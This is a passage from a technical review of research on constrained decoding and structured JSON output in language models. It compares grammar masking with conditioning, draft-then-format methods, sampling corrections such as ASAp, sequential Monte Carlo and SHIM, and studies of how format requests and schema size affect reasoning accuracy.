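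Beam search with three candidates takes roughly three times as much computation per output as greedy decoding. At every model size, the trained model with greedy decoding beat beam search on gloss and abstracts but lost on names. Tuccio and colleagues describe the deficit on names as slight, which is fair for the two smaller models (1.2 and 0.7 points) but not for the largest (7.0 points).

For the smallest model, they also spent more computation on each request by drawing ten outputs under the mask and keeping the one with the best reverse score. This method scored 43.0 on abstracts and 34.6 on gloss, while the trained model scored 40.0 and 55.4 on the same test sets. So whether the reverse score is more useful for choosing between finished outputs or for training depends on the task.

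Tuccio and colleagues trained each configuration once, so the results don't show how much a second training run would differ. They did not compare their method with fine-tuning or a correctness reward, either of which a developer with labelled data could use. Training took about 5 to 18 hours on one high-end GPU, with 2,000 to 4,000 inputs per task. Those inputs needed no labels, but the prompts included 1 to 20 worked examples.

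### What each reward does alone

Training with either reward alone can make a model perform worse than it did before. On abstracts, the smallest model lost more than seven points with either reward alone. On names, training with only the reverse reward cut the largest model's score from 75.2 to 59.7.

The direct reward favours outputs with little in them. The smallest model, trained on this reward alone, left empty 23.7% of the name fields that should have had a value, compared with 8.6% before training. Beam search had a similar fault in Geng, Josifoski and colleagues' experiments. With the reverse reward alone, the model left only 2.1% of those name fields empty, but its F1 score was lower than with the direct reward, probably because it filled fields that should have been empty or put wrong names in others.

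On gloss, the direct reward increased the use of "X", a catch-all term, while the reverse reward increased the use of trap terms such as "THERE-DESC". In the "THEREFORE-DESC" example, beam search avoided the trap but replaced three meaningful terms with "X". That output scored only 11 BLEU, yet the frozen model rated it almost as likely as the correct translation (−1.02 against −0.98). Its reverse reward was by far the lowest of the outputs compared. The model trained on both rewards scored 80 BLEU on the same sentence.

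An equal mix is the only version that beat the untrained greedy decoder in every setting, but a single reward did better than the mix in four of the nine. For the smallest model, a quarter weight on the reverse reward was best for abstracts and names, and three quarters was best for gloss. A developer needs labelled test data to find the right weight, which weakens the appeal of a method that requires no labels for training.

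### A model that failed under unfamiliar grammars

A model may also learn to work under one kind of mask but still fail under another. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found such a case when they gave 500 competition mathematics problems to gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. It scored 88.9% when it answered in free-form text. The table shows the change from that score in percentage points, averaged over three versions of the prompt.

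| Format | Requested in the prompt only | Also enforced by a grammar |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | −0.5 | +2.2 |
| Markdown | −0.6 | −8.9 |
| LaTeX | −2.3 | −28.7 |
| XML | −2.7 | −59.4 |

XML marks fields with named tags, and LaTeX is a notation for typesetting documents. The model could evidently answer in either format when the prompt asked for it, so enforcement caused the collapse. The XML grammar had a reasoning field before the answer field, but the model stopped using it. Its outputs shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints," which the grammar accepts because they are text between the right tags.

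The XML grammar also banned angle brackets inside the text, so the model couldn't write a less-than sign. That might have hindered some solutions, but it can't be the only cause of the collapse, because the older gpt-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar.

Lee and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained gpt-5.4-nano for structured output in JSON and that this training did not carry over to other grammars. This is a conjecture, since they had no access to the model's training. The service might also handle the two models differently. Training on JSON did seem to carry over to other notations for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, but that test measured correct structure, whereas gpt-5.4-nano produced well-formed XML and failed at the mathematics.

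If the conjecture is right, a developer who combines the two methods has to use the same schema in training and decoding. If the shop added "mixed" to its schema, its model would still have trained with the old list. Tuccio and colleagues acknowledge that a new grammar requires retraining. They trained a separate model for each task, so their experiments don't show whether training under many grammars would prepare a model for one it hasn't seen.

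## Does masking tokens change which answer comes out?

A masked decoder checks whether a token can still lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to complete that output. In Tuccio and colleagues' sign-language example, the decoder accepted "THE" and then had to force an ending that the model gave almost no probability.

Researchers disagree about how much masking matters. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that masking distorts the model's distribution over outputs. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen and colleagues) proves that, under certain assumptions, masking can't make a right answer less probable. Both results are correct, and they don't conflict because they compare masking with different alternatives.

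### Masking compared with conditioning

One alternative to a mask is rejection sampling, in which the developer samples without a mask and discards outputs until a valid one appears. The result follows the model's distribution conditioned on a valid whole output. With x for the prompt, s for an output and L for the set of valid outputs, that is

P(s | x, valid) = P(s | x) / Z if s ∈ L, and 0 otherwise

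Z = sum of P(u | x) over all u ∈ L

Z is the probability that an unmasked output is valid, so rejection sampling takes 1/Z attempts on average. The formula divides every valid output's probability by Z, so a valid output that was twice as probable as another remains twice as probable.

A masked decoder divides by the feasible mass at every step instead. For a valid output of n tokens, multiplying the steps together gives

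Q(s | x) = P(s | x) / (F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ)

where Fₜ is the feasible mass just before token t. This denominator depends on the output. Masking gives a bigger boost to outputs that pass through points where the model puts little probability on the allowed tokens.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with a small example adapted from Park, Wang and colleagues. Each output is a string of five binary digits. If the first digit is 0, the rest must be 0 too, so the valid strings are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. The model gives each digit a probability of 1/2 at every step, so each of the 32 possible strings has a probability of 1/32.

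Under conditioning, Z is 17/32, so each valid string has probability (1/32) ÷ (17/32) = 1/17. With a mask, both first digits are legal, so the decoder picks 0 half the time and must then write four more zeros. The feasible mass at each of those four steps is 1/2, and their product is 1/16, so 00000 has probability (1/32) ÷ (1/16) = 1/2. No tokens are blocked after an initial 1, so each string that starts with 1 keeps its probability of 1/32.

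| String | Model alone | Masking | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 16 that start with 1 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 15 invalid strings | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

The invalid strings had 15/32 of the total probability. Conditioning divides this equally among the 17 valid strings, while masking moves all of it to 00000.

Park, Wang and colleagues found the same effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string that ends in 1, and without a mask it wrote one about 90% of the time. With a mask for this grammar, it did so only 30% of the time, because every output that started with 0 had to be 00000.

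To sample from the conditioned distribution token by token, a decoder would need to know c(w), the probability that the model would reach a valid output if it continued freely from the text w. It would then choose each token v with a probability proportional to

P(v | x, w) × c(wv)

In the binary example, c is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1, so the first digit should be 0 with probability 1/17. A mask in effect sets c to 1 whenever a valid ending exists. Calculating c exactly is impractical for a real model because it means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations.

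### Why masking can't lower a right answer's probability

Nguyen and colleagues fix the prompt x and the reasoning R that the model has already written. They then consider the probability of the right answer y*. If the schema admits y*,

Q(y* | x, R) = P(y* | x, R) / (F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ) ≥ P(y* | x, R)

Every feasible mass is at most 1, so dividing by these masses can't lower the probability of y*. It raises that probability if, at any step on the path to y*, the mask blocks a token the model might have chosen.

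If the right answer in the binary example is 10110, its probability is 1/32 with or without the mask, as the theorem allows. Conditioning on a valid output would raise it to 1/17, nearly twice as much. The theorem compares masking with a single unmasked attempt, where an invalid output counts as a failure. The distortion argument compares masking with retrying until the output is valid, which takes about 1.9 attempts on average here.

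The theorem is about sampling, but a similar argument works for greedy decoding. If an unmasked greedy decoder would write the right answer in a valid form, each token it picks is the most probable one and is allowed by the mask, so a masked greedy decoder picks the same tokens.

The inequality also limits how much a mask can change. It holds for every valid output, right or wrong, so the valid outputs together gain exactly the probability that the invalid ones lose, which is 1 − Z. If 99% of a model's unmasked outputs are valid, masking can change any result's probability by at most one percentage point. Distortion is therefore mainly a problem for models that often break the schema without a mask.

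### Right answers in the wrong format

The theorem depends on how strictly the experimenter marks answers. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if it is in the wrong format, such as an object inside a code fence, and they admit this may seem harsh.

In a hypothetical case, a model labeling a ticket writes a JSON object in a code fence with the right label 70% of the time and with a wrong label 10% of the time. The other 20% of the time it writes a bare object, and half of those are right. A mask for bare JSON forces the model to start with a curly bracket, after which it is right half the time. If only bare JSON is accepted, the mask raises accuracy from 10% to 50%. If the software that reads the output strips code fences, the mask lowers accuracy from 80% to 50%.

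Nguyen and colleagues say the schema must allow every format the developer would accept. Otherwise it excludes some right answers, and the theorem's assumption fails. The same applies to different ways of writing an answer, such as "28" and "28.00".

The theorem also assumes the reasoning is fixed. A mask that covers the reasoning may block some reasoning that leads to the right answer and some that leads to wrong ones, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the net effect is unpredictable in general. But under strict marking, masking can't lower the expected score if it blocks only outputs that the marker would reject, because the inequality then holds for every acceptable combination of reasoning and answer.

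The theorem applies only when the prompt is the same with and without the mask, so it doesn't cover the effect of asking for JSON in the prompt. In Nguyen and colleagues' own experiments with matched prompts, masked outputs scored at least as well as unmasked ones.

### Feasible mass and the projection account

Reddy and colleagues, in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, describe masking as a projection: it replaces the model's distribution with the nearest one that gives blocked tokens no probability. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

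KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(v) × log(Q(v) / P(v))

Masking multiplies the probability of each allowed token by 1/F, so the ratio inside the logarithm is always 1/F and the distance is log(1/F). In the ticket example, the feasible mass for the sentiment field was 0.60, so the distance was 0.51. A feasible mass of 0.01 would give 4.6. These distances add up over an output, and Reddy and colleagues call the expected total the projection tax.

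In the binary example, masking raises the log-probability of the string with four forced zeros by 4 × log 2 = 2.77 and leaves the strings that start with 1 unchanged. The average increase, which is the masked distribution's KL divergence from the model, is 1.39. Conditioning also projects the model's distribution onto the valid outputs, but it projects the distribution over whole outputs in a single step. Its KL divergence from the model is log(1/Z) = log(32/17) = 0.63, and no distribution over valid outputs can be closer.

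Masking can incur a large tax without biasing the choice between valid outputs. For example, every valid ticket starts with a curly bracket. If a chatty model gives that bracket a probability of 0.001, the mask adds 6.9 to the tax and multiplies the probability of every valid ticket by 1,000, so their relative odds stay the same. Masking changes those odds only when the product of the feasible masses differs from one valid output to another.

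The forced bracket can also do harm by making the model continue from an opening it would rarely have written, where its predictions may be worse. Conditioning on validity can't fix this, because every valid output has to start with the same bracket.

### Writing a free draft before the masked answer

Reddy and colleagues propose draft-conditioned constrained decoding, which has two passes. The model first writes a draft d without a mask, then generates the final output with the mask, conditioned on both the prompt and the draft. The allowed tokens stay the same, but the decoder now uses P(v | x, d, w) instead of P(v | x, w). Once the draft contains the answer, the second pass only has to put it into JSON, so the model gives more probability to brackets, field names and other legal tokens. This raises the feasible mass and lowers the tax.

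In one example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x, and the schema had a single answer field. With the mask alone, the model answered 27, with a probability of 0.46. With a draft, it gave the correct answer, 14, a probability of nearly 1. Without a draft, the feasible mass (the total probability of the tokens the schema allows) was close to zero for the first tokens.

This example doesn't show that low feasible mass caused the error. Both answers come after the same forced opening, so the opening can't have changed the odds between them. The number 27 is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate step, which suggests the model lacked room to finish the calculation. A draft provides that room and also raises the feasible mass.

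Whatever the cause, the method works well in Reddy and colleagues' tests, which used six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics and logic problems. An answer counted only if it was both right and valid. The average score rose from 32.9% with an ordinary mask to 43.5% with a draft. The table gives some of the results, in per cent.

| Model | GSM8K, mask | GSM8K, draft and mask | MATH500, mask | MATH500, draft and mask |
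|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.2 | 39.0 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.4 | 73.9 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.6 | 91.3 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 83.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.4 | 95.2 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

The gains were smaller on the logic problems in FOLIO, where the 1-billion-parameter model solved four more and the 3-billion-parameter model solved two more.

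A draft takes extra computation, but spending that computation on more masked samples helped less. When Reddy and colleagues took a majority vote over 13 masked outputs, the average GSM8K score rose from 64% to 73%, still below the 78% for a single draft. The second pass can also run on a small model. A 7-billion-parameter model writing the draft and a 1.5-billion-parameter model formatting it scored about 91% on GSM8K, compared with 86% for the masked 14-billion-parameter model.

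Reddy and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the mask from that of the prompt. They scored MATH500 answers on correctness alone, ignoring format. Describing the schema in the prompt lowered the six models' scores by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and adding the mask lowered them by a further 9 to 28 points. They attribute the second drop to low feasible mass. But the mask also prevents a model from writing its working outside the object, so lost reasoning could also explain the drop.

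One of their results is hard to reconcile with the no-harm theorem. On GSM8K, the 14-billion-parameter model gave correct and valid answers 91.1% of the time when the schema was only in the prompt, but 86.4% with a mask. A mask shouldn't cause such a drop if the prompt and the accepted outputs are the same. The two runs probably differed in something else, such as the wording of the prompt or how much text the grader allowed around the object.

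### Learning from earlier samples

Other researchers leave the prompt unchanged and try to get closer to the conditioned distribution. Park, Wang and colleagues estimate c from earlier samples. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts as an ordinary mask. After each output, it calculates how much probability the mask blocked at each step and lowers its estimates of c to match. In the binary example, one sample of 00000 is enough to find that c is 1/16 after a first 0.

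Park, Wang and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as the number of samples grows. Convergence can be very slow in practice. They sampled from Mistral-7B on 36 problems, and on some of them the distribution had barely improved after 2,000 samples. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that the algorithm has to encounter each kind of error before it can avoid it, so it works well only if a few errors account for most of the invalid outputs. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes the algorithm as too inefficient for practical use.

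The estimates also apply to only one prompt. Each of the shop's tickets is a new prompt, so the algorithm would have to start again for every ticket.

Its effect on correctness was mixed. It produced correct programs 38% more often than masking on problems that involve bit operations, but 73% less often on problems that involve text strings, counting only the string problems that both methods could solve. On one problem, 1,588 of its 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 for masking. On another, it produced 69 correct samples, compared with 363 for masking.

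Slow convergence is part of the reason, but even perfect conditioning can make answers worse. For example, the shop's original schema requires at least one complaint, even for a thank-you note. The model might label such a note "positive" 90% of the time and invent a complaint in only 2% of those cases. It might label the note "negative" 5% of the time and list a complaint in 95% of those. Conditioning discards the outputs with no complaints, which makes "negative" more than twice as probable as "positive". A mask would usually keep the right label but force the model to add a false complaint.

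### Reweighting several outputs at once

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, correct the distortion within a single request. Their method writes several outputs, called particles, in parallel. It repeats three steps:

1. Each particle gets one more token under the mask.
2. The program multiplies the particle's weight by the feasible mass at that step.
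3. It draws a new set of particles in proportion to their weights, so it copies promising ones and drops others.

The weights undo the division in the masking formula. Ten particles in the binary example would include about five copies of 00000, each with a final weight of 1/16, and five other strings with a weight of 1. The share of the total weight that belongs to 00000 is then (5/16) ÷ (5/16 + 5) = 1/17, as it should be. (This leaves out the third step, which saves computation by dropping poor particles early.)

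The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as executing a half-written program to see whether it crashes.

Loula and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately with ten particles. Accuracy at translating questions into database queries was 53.1% without a mask, 55.9% with a mask, and 59.7% with a mask and corrected weights. Correcting the weights also raised the average quality score for designing drug-like molecules from 0.19 to 0.23, but it made no significant difference to describing planning goals in formal notation. The full method, which adds slow checks and resampling, had much larger effects on the last two tasks, raising the molecule score to 0.58 and accuracy on planning goals from 8.6% with a mask to 41.9%.

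Loula and colleagues conclude that the bias from masking may be fairly mild in such tasks. They report that the slow checks rarely add more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but the method also has to generate ten outputs instead of one. More particles also don't guarantee a better result. When Tuccio and colleagues tried the full method on sign-language gloss, it scored 23.6 BLEU, compared with 33.9 for masked greedy decoding.

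### Predicting validity from the parser's state

Özgü and colleagues avoid repeated sampling by training a small program, called SHIM, to predict c. They draw 1,000 unmasked outputs for a grammar and record whether each is valid. SHIM learns from these to estimate the chance of a valid ending, given the candidate token, the parser's position in the grammar and its progress through the current word. The grammar engine already tracks the last two. During generation, the decoder multiplies the probability of each allowed token by SHIM's estimate and rescales. This never unblocks a token, so the output is still guaranteed to be valid.

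Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for operations on bits. On 12 of them, the version based on logistic regression, a simple statistical model, came closer to the conditioned distribution than plain masking did. It took 2.5 seconds per output on average, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. They suspect it was faster than masking because it avoided dead ends that require long completions. Fitting the regression took at most five minutes per grammar.

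The comparison with ASAp is somewhat unfair, because ASAp ran for only 100 samples, far too few to expect it to converge. But running it longer was impractical on harder grammars. With a full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one sample, while SHIM took three to four seconds.

The evidence for SHIM on database queries is limited. Özgü and colleagues tested only four queries, and plain masking stayed closer to the conditioned distribution on one of them. They measured only closeness to that distribution, so their results don't show whether the corrected outputs were right more often.

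The shop uses one schema all year, so SHIM would need to be fitted only once for all its tickets. However, SHIM's estimates don't depend on the ticket's text. They could reflect how often models leave the complaints list empty after the label "positive", but not whether a particular customer had complained.

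## Where the loss in reasoning quality comes from

ASAp, SHIM and the other corrections for masking can recover only the accuracy lost to masking. If most of the format tax has another cause, even a perfect correction would leave most of it in place.

Researchers offer three explanations for the loss. Some attribute it to the prompt, because asking for JSON changes how a model reasons whether or not a decoder enforces the format. Reddy and colleagues attribute it to the mask, arguing in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that enforcing a format while the model writes often disrupts its reasoning. Others attribute it to limited capacity, because keeping track of brackets, field names and escaped quotation marks competes with solving the problem. On this view, a strong model loses nothing on an easy task, but the loss is large when a model is near its limit.

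The prompt and the mask can each introduce a loss in reasoning quality. Limited capacity may be the reason they do, so the capacity explanation is compatible with either of the other two.

### One prompt, with and without the mask

Lee and colleagues designed *The Format Tax* (April 2026) to measure the effects of the prompt and the mask separately. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models on 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and 500 logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, with small schemas. For mathematics, each schema had a reasoning field followed by an answer field.

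The models answered under three conditions: free-form text, a prompt that requested the format, and the same prompt plus a mask. The drop in accuracy from the first condition to the second measures the effect of the prompt, and any further drop in the third measures the effect of the mask. A correct answer counted even if the output broke the format.

About a third of the measured loss on mathematics came from grading errors. A fixed program failed to recognize many correct answers in structured outputs. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with a language model that compared each answer with the key, the average loss fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

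With a prompt that contained both the schema and worked examples, requesting the format lowered the six open models' accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it with the mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Averaged over all three versions of the prompt, accuracy was 61.5% in free-form text, 57.3% with the format requested and 55.7% with it enforced. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format that Lee and colleagues tested, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and 36 of those showed it with the request alone.

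The mask has a small effect on average but a larger one on mathematics in JSON, which is probably the most familiar case. The table shows the change from free-form accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Free-form accuracy (%) | JSON requested | JSON also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4 | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 91.4 | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 90.5 | −6.3 | −9.8 |
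| SmolLM3-3B | 67.4 | −11.9 | −22.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7 | −1.0 | −0.9 |

Here the request lowered scores by 6.6 points on average, and the mask lowered them by another 4.3. The mask helped in other cases, such as when Nemotron 3 Nano had to write its mathematics in LaTeX. Its score fell 24.7 points with the request alone but only 4.2 with the mask. The overall average is therefore small partly because gains and losses cancel.

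The losses in JSON may again come from the mask blocking reasoning that the model would otherwise have written out. Without a mask, only 65% of the JSON outputs were valid, and Lee and colleagues graded leniently, so a model could get credit for an answer it had worked out partly outside the JSON object.

### How the request changes an answer

Lee and colleagues found that most structured outputs were shorter than free-form ones. In about 110,000 pairs of answers to the same question, 71% of the structured answers had fewer tokens, and the median difference was 162 tokens. This casts doubt on an early hypothesis about the loss in quality. *ToolScan* (2024), a benchmark of errors in tool use, suggested that extra spaces, colons and indentation leave a smaller share of the output for the task.

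Answers that were right in free-form text were most likely to become wrong when the format request made the response much longer or shorter. More than 40% became wrong at those extremes, and the pattern was nearly the same with and without the decoding mask. This fits the idea that the format request makes models skip or redirect some of their reasoning, but it is only a correlation.

Chance probably caused much of the switching between right and wrong answers. When the format was requested, 24.1% of the answers that had been right became wrong, which on its own would have lowered accuracy by about 15 points. The net loss was about 4 points, so enough wrong answers must have become right to raise accuracy by roughly 11 points. Each model answered each question once, with random sampling. A second free-form run would have measured how many answers change when the prompt stays the same.

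Separating reasoning from formatting gives stronger evidence. Two-pass generation significantly improved on the single pass in 42 of the 72 combinations and did worse in 2. Adding a thinking block improved results in 43 and worsened them in 11. The thinking result is especially informative because the prompt still requests the format. Models spent more thinking tokens on hard questions whether or not they had to produce structured output, and at most 3% of the sentences in their thinking mentioned formats. Most of the harm from the format request therefore seems to occur when the model has to reason and format at the same time. Adding the schema or worked examples to the prompt left most of the loss in place.

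Two-pass generation sometimes beat free-form text, even though it only rewrites a free-form answer. On the science questions, Olmo 3.1 32B scored an average of 8 points above its free-form baseline with this method. Either the second call corrected some answers, or the grading failed to recognize some correct free-form answers. In the second case, the study understates the loss in reasoning quality.

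The loss of written-out reasoning steps can't explain the whole drop in quality. Lee and colleagues also had five models write essays and other texts in LaTeX, and a language model judged the quality. Scores fell by 5 to 16 points, and removing the LaTeX before judging hardly changed the scores. Two-pass generation recovered part of the loss in every case, but a thinking block did not reliably help.

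Requesting a format can change even answers that need no working. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) describes a test with questions such as "Name a tree", which have many equally good answers. When the prompt requested a data format, the models gave the most common answers more often. Average surprisal, which measures how unusual an answer is, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. The shift was statistically clear for only six of the 44 models individually, and it concerns variety, not accuracy.

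### Newer commercial models

When the format was only requested, three of the four commercial models scored higher on average than in free-form text: Claude Haiku 4.5 by 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and gpt-5.4-nano by 2.5 points each. The older gpt-5-nano scored 5.2 points lower, and 8.0 points lower when a mask enforced the format. Enforcement also sharply lowered gpt-5.4-nano's scores in every format except JSON, as described earlier.

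Most of the gains for Grok and gpt-5.4-nano came from the logic puzzles. For each model, Lee and colleagues read 100 cases in which only the structured answer was right, and found that most of the free-form failures were real reasoning errors. They suggest that the template helped the models work through the clues more reliably.

These results show that asking for JSON doesn't always reduce accuracy, but they don't explain why accuracy holds up in these models. Their developers may have trained them on structured output, or more capable models may generally be less affected. Among the open models, size alone doesn't predict the loss. When asked for JSON, Qwen3-32B lost 5.8 points, Olmo 3.1 32B lost 0.9 and SmolLM3-3B lost 3.4.

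### Matched prompts and strict marking

In January 2026, Nguyen and colleagues warned that constrained decoding can restrict a model's reasoning. By October, they attributed the loss in reasoning quality to the prompt, based on experiments that kept the prompt and the expected format the same with and without a mask.

They tested ten models on the tasks with four and eight names, both with reasoning inside a JSON object and with free reasoning followed by an object. In the 40 resulting comparisons between an unmasked model and one with a pure format constraint, the mask never lowered the average score.

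SmolLM3-3B provides the clearest evidence of a prompt effect. On the four-name version, it scored 53.6% when it reasoned in prose first and 0.2% when prompted to reason inside the object. The mask changed neither score. Unreadable output is unlikely to be the cause, because on the eight-name version the model got every answer wrong even though 97.6% of its unmasked JSON could be parsed.

The marking rule makes other results harder to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues counted an unparseable output as wrong, whereas Lee and colleagues searched it for the answer. A format constraint raised Qwen3.5-9B's score for JSON on four names from 23.1% to 86.7%. The model's reasoning can't have improved that much, so most of the gain probably came from answers that could now be parsed.

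The same rule can hide harm done by the mask, as in the earlier example of the code fence. Some unmasked models reasoned in prose before writing the object and scored zero for it, so a mask that prevented this reasoning did not appear to lower their scores. The two studies' conclusions about the mask can therefore differ even if neither study made a mistake.

Even with a mask, models usually scored lower when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned in prose, and weaker models tended to lose more. On GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.4% when it reasoned inside the object and 75.8% when it reasoned freely first. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 90.9% and 91.4%. The capacity account predicts this pattern.

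### Testing the capacity account

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested that account directly, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Most results come from samples of 100 problems. The main test used the hardest of the five levels in MATH, the collection that MATH-500 also comes from.

The JSON schema in that test was much larger than those Lee and colleagues or Tam and colleagues used. It required the model to restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty, list known and unknown values with units, name possible pitfalls, check every step and describe an alternative method.

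A long prompt might lower accuracy by itself, so Fan added a control that asked for the same content in ordinary prose under headings. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Simple request to reason | Detailed prose | Same content in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The detailed instructions lowered Haiku's and GPT-4o mini's scores by 8 to 9 points even when the answers were in prose. Writing the same content as JSON lowered them by a further 28 and 19 points, respectively. None of these conditions used a mask, so the whole loss comes from the request and the model's response to it. On GSM8K, which is easy for all four models, the same JSON schema changed scores by at most 4 points.

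Fan then tested schemas of four sizes on the same hard problems. The minimal schema had only an answer field. The light one added a field for reasoning, the medium one had fields for an approach and a list of steps, and the heavy one was the full schema.

| Model | No schema | Minimal | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
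| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

No model lost more than a point with the light schema, but the losses grew as the schema required more. GPT-4o's 17% with the minimal schema has a different cause, since that schema had no place for the model to write its working. The other models probably wrote theirs outside the object, which nothing prevented.

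Forced function calling has the same effect as the minimal schema, but the model can't avoid it. The service requires the model to reply with a tool call, and in practice the models wrote only the call's arguments. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 10%, and its median output from 752 tokens to 328. When GPT-4o could choose whether to call the tool, it wrote both reasoning and a call in 70 of 100 responses and scored 57%, about the same as in free-form text.

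Fan also told the models to reason freely before writing JSON. Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, and GPT-4o mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%. Fan attributes the gains to delaying the JSON, but the delayed version also used a much smaller object, close to the medium schema. Haiku scored 86.0% with the medium schema and no delay, so the smaller object could explain all of its gain. GPT-4o mini scored 47.1% with the medium schema, so the delay itself may have added about 10 points for that model.

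### Claude Haiku 4.5 in the two studies

Haiku 4.5 gained about a point on MATH-500 when Lee and colleagues requested JSON, but lost 36 points in Fan's main test. The studies differ in schema size, difficulty and how many tokens the model could write.

Difficulty alone can't be the cause. On Fan's hardest problems, Haiku scored 90.3% with the light schema, slightly better than its 86.0% without a schema. The light schema has the same two fields as Lee and colleagues' schema for mathematics, so the two studies' results agree where their schemas match.

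Most of the 36-point loss comes from outputs that reached the token limit. Fan's standard limit was 2,048 tokens. With the heavy schema, 49 of Haiku's 100 responses reached it, and 45 of those were wrong. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens increased accuracy from 52.5% to 81.7%. At 8,192 tokens, the limit Lee and colleagues used, accuracy was 84.0% and only 2% of responses were cut off.

With enough space, Haiku scored 84.0% in JSON, 4.7 points below the 88.7% it scored with the simple request. Its JSON score was also higher than the 80.7% it scored in the prose control, which had the same content, although the lower limit may have reduced the prose score too. There is therefore little evidence that JSON syntax interfered with Haiku's reasoning. Hard problems needed long solutions, which did not fit within the lower limit alongside the large amount of text the heavy schema required. On the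 easy GSM8K problems, Haiku scored 96% with and without the heavy schema.

### What remains of the capacity account

The main evidence that formatting competes with reasoning now comes from GPT-4o mini. None of its responses reached the length limit, and quadrupling that limit raised its score with the heavy schema only from 34% to 36%. It also did far better with the same content in prose. But it's an old, small model, and nobody outside OpenAI can examine how it processes a schema.

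Spare capacity is also hard to measure separately from the result it is supposed to explain. Sonnet and Haiku score almost the same on the hard problems without a schema, so accuracy doesn't show which has spare capacity. Fan proposes measuring it by solution length. On problems that both solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. But that difference would predict that Haiku has trouble with a token limit just as well as it would predict competition between tasks.

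Across four models and four harder tests, Fan found that JSON lowered a model's score on a test less when the model scored well on the other tests. Measuring capacity on the other tests avoids using the same score twice, and the relationship was statistically significant (p = 0.004). The data included Haiku's truncated responses, but the correlation became stronger when Fan replaced Haiku's loss with the estimate unaffected by truncation.

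Heavy schemas may hurt Sonnet's reasoning more than the tables suggest. When Fan later repeated the heavy-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the service that runs the model. Whatever the cause, a result that can change by 30 points is weak evidence that strong models can follow any schema without reasoning worse.

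Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 AIME problems. It scored 96.2% in free-form text and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free-form text and three only in JSON. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time (p = 0.092). The same proportions on twice as many problems would have given p = 0.009. With extended thinking, Opus scored 94.7% in JSON. These results suggest that a stronger model may still lose a little accuracy on hard problems when it answers in JSON, but they don't establish it.

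The other figures are also uncertain because the samples are small. A score near 50% on 100 problems has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Fan repeated the main tests three times, but on the same 100 problems, so the repetitions don't show how much the scores would change with different problems.

### Very small models and a surprising mask effect

If limited capacity causes the loss in reasoning quality, the smallest models should lose the most. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 generated problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. It compared requesting JSON in the prompt with using a decoding mask to enforce a JSON object that had only an answer field.

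The mask raised validity from 61.5% to 100% and lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. These accuracy figures include right answers in invalid objects. If those answers are counted as wrong, accuracy fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%.

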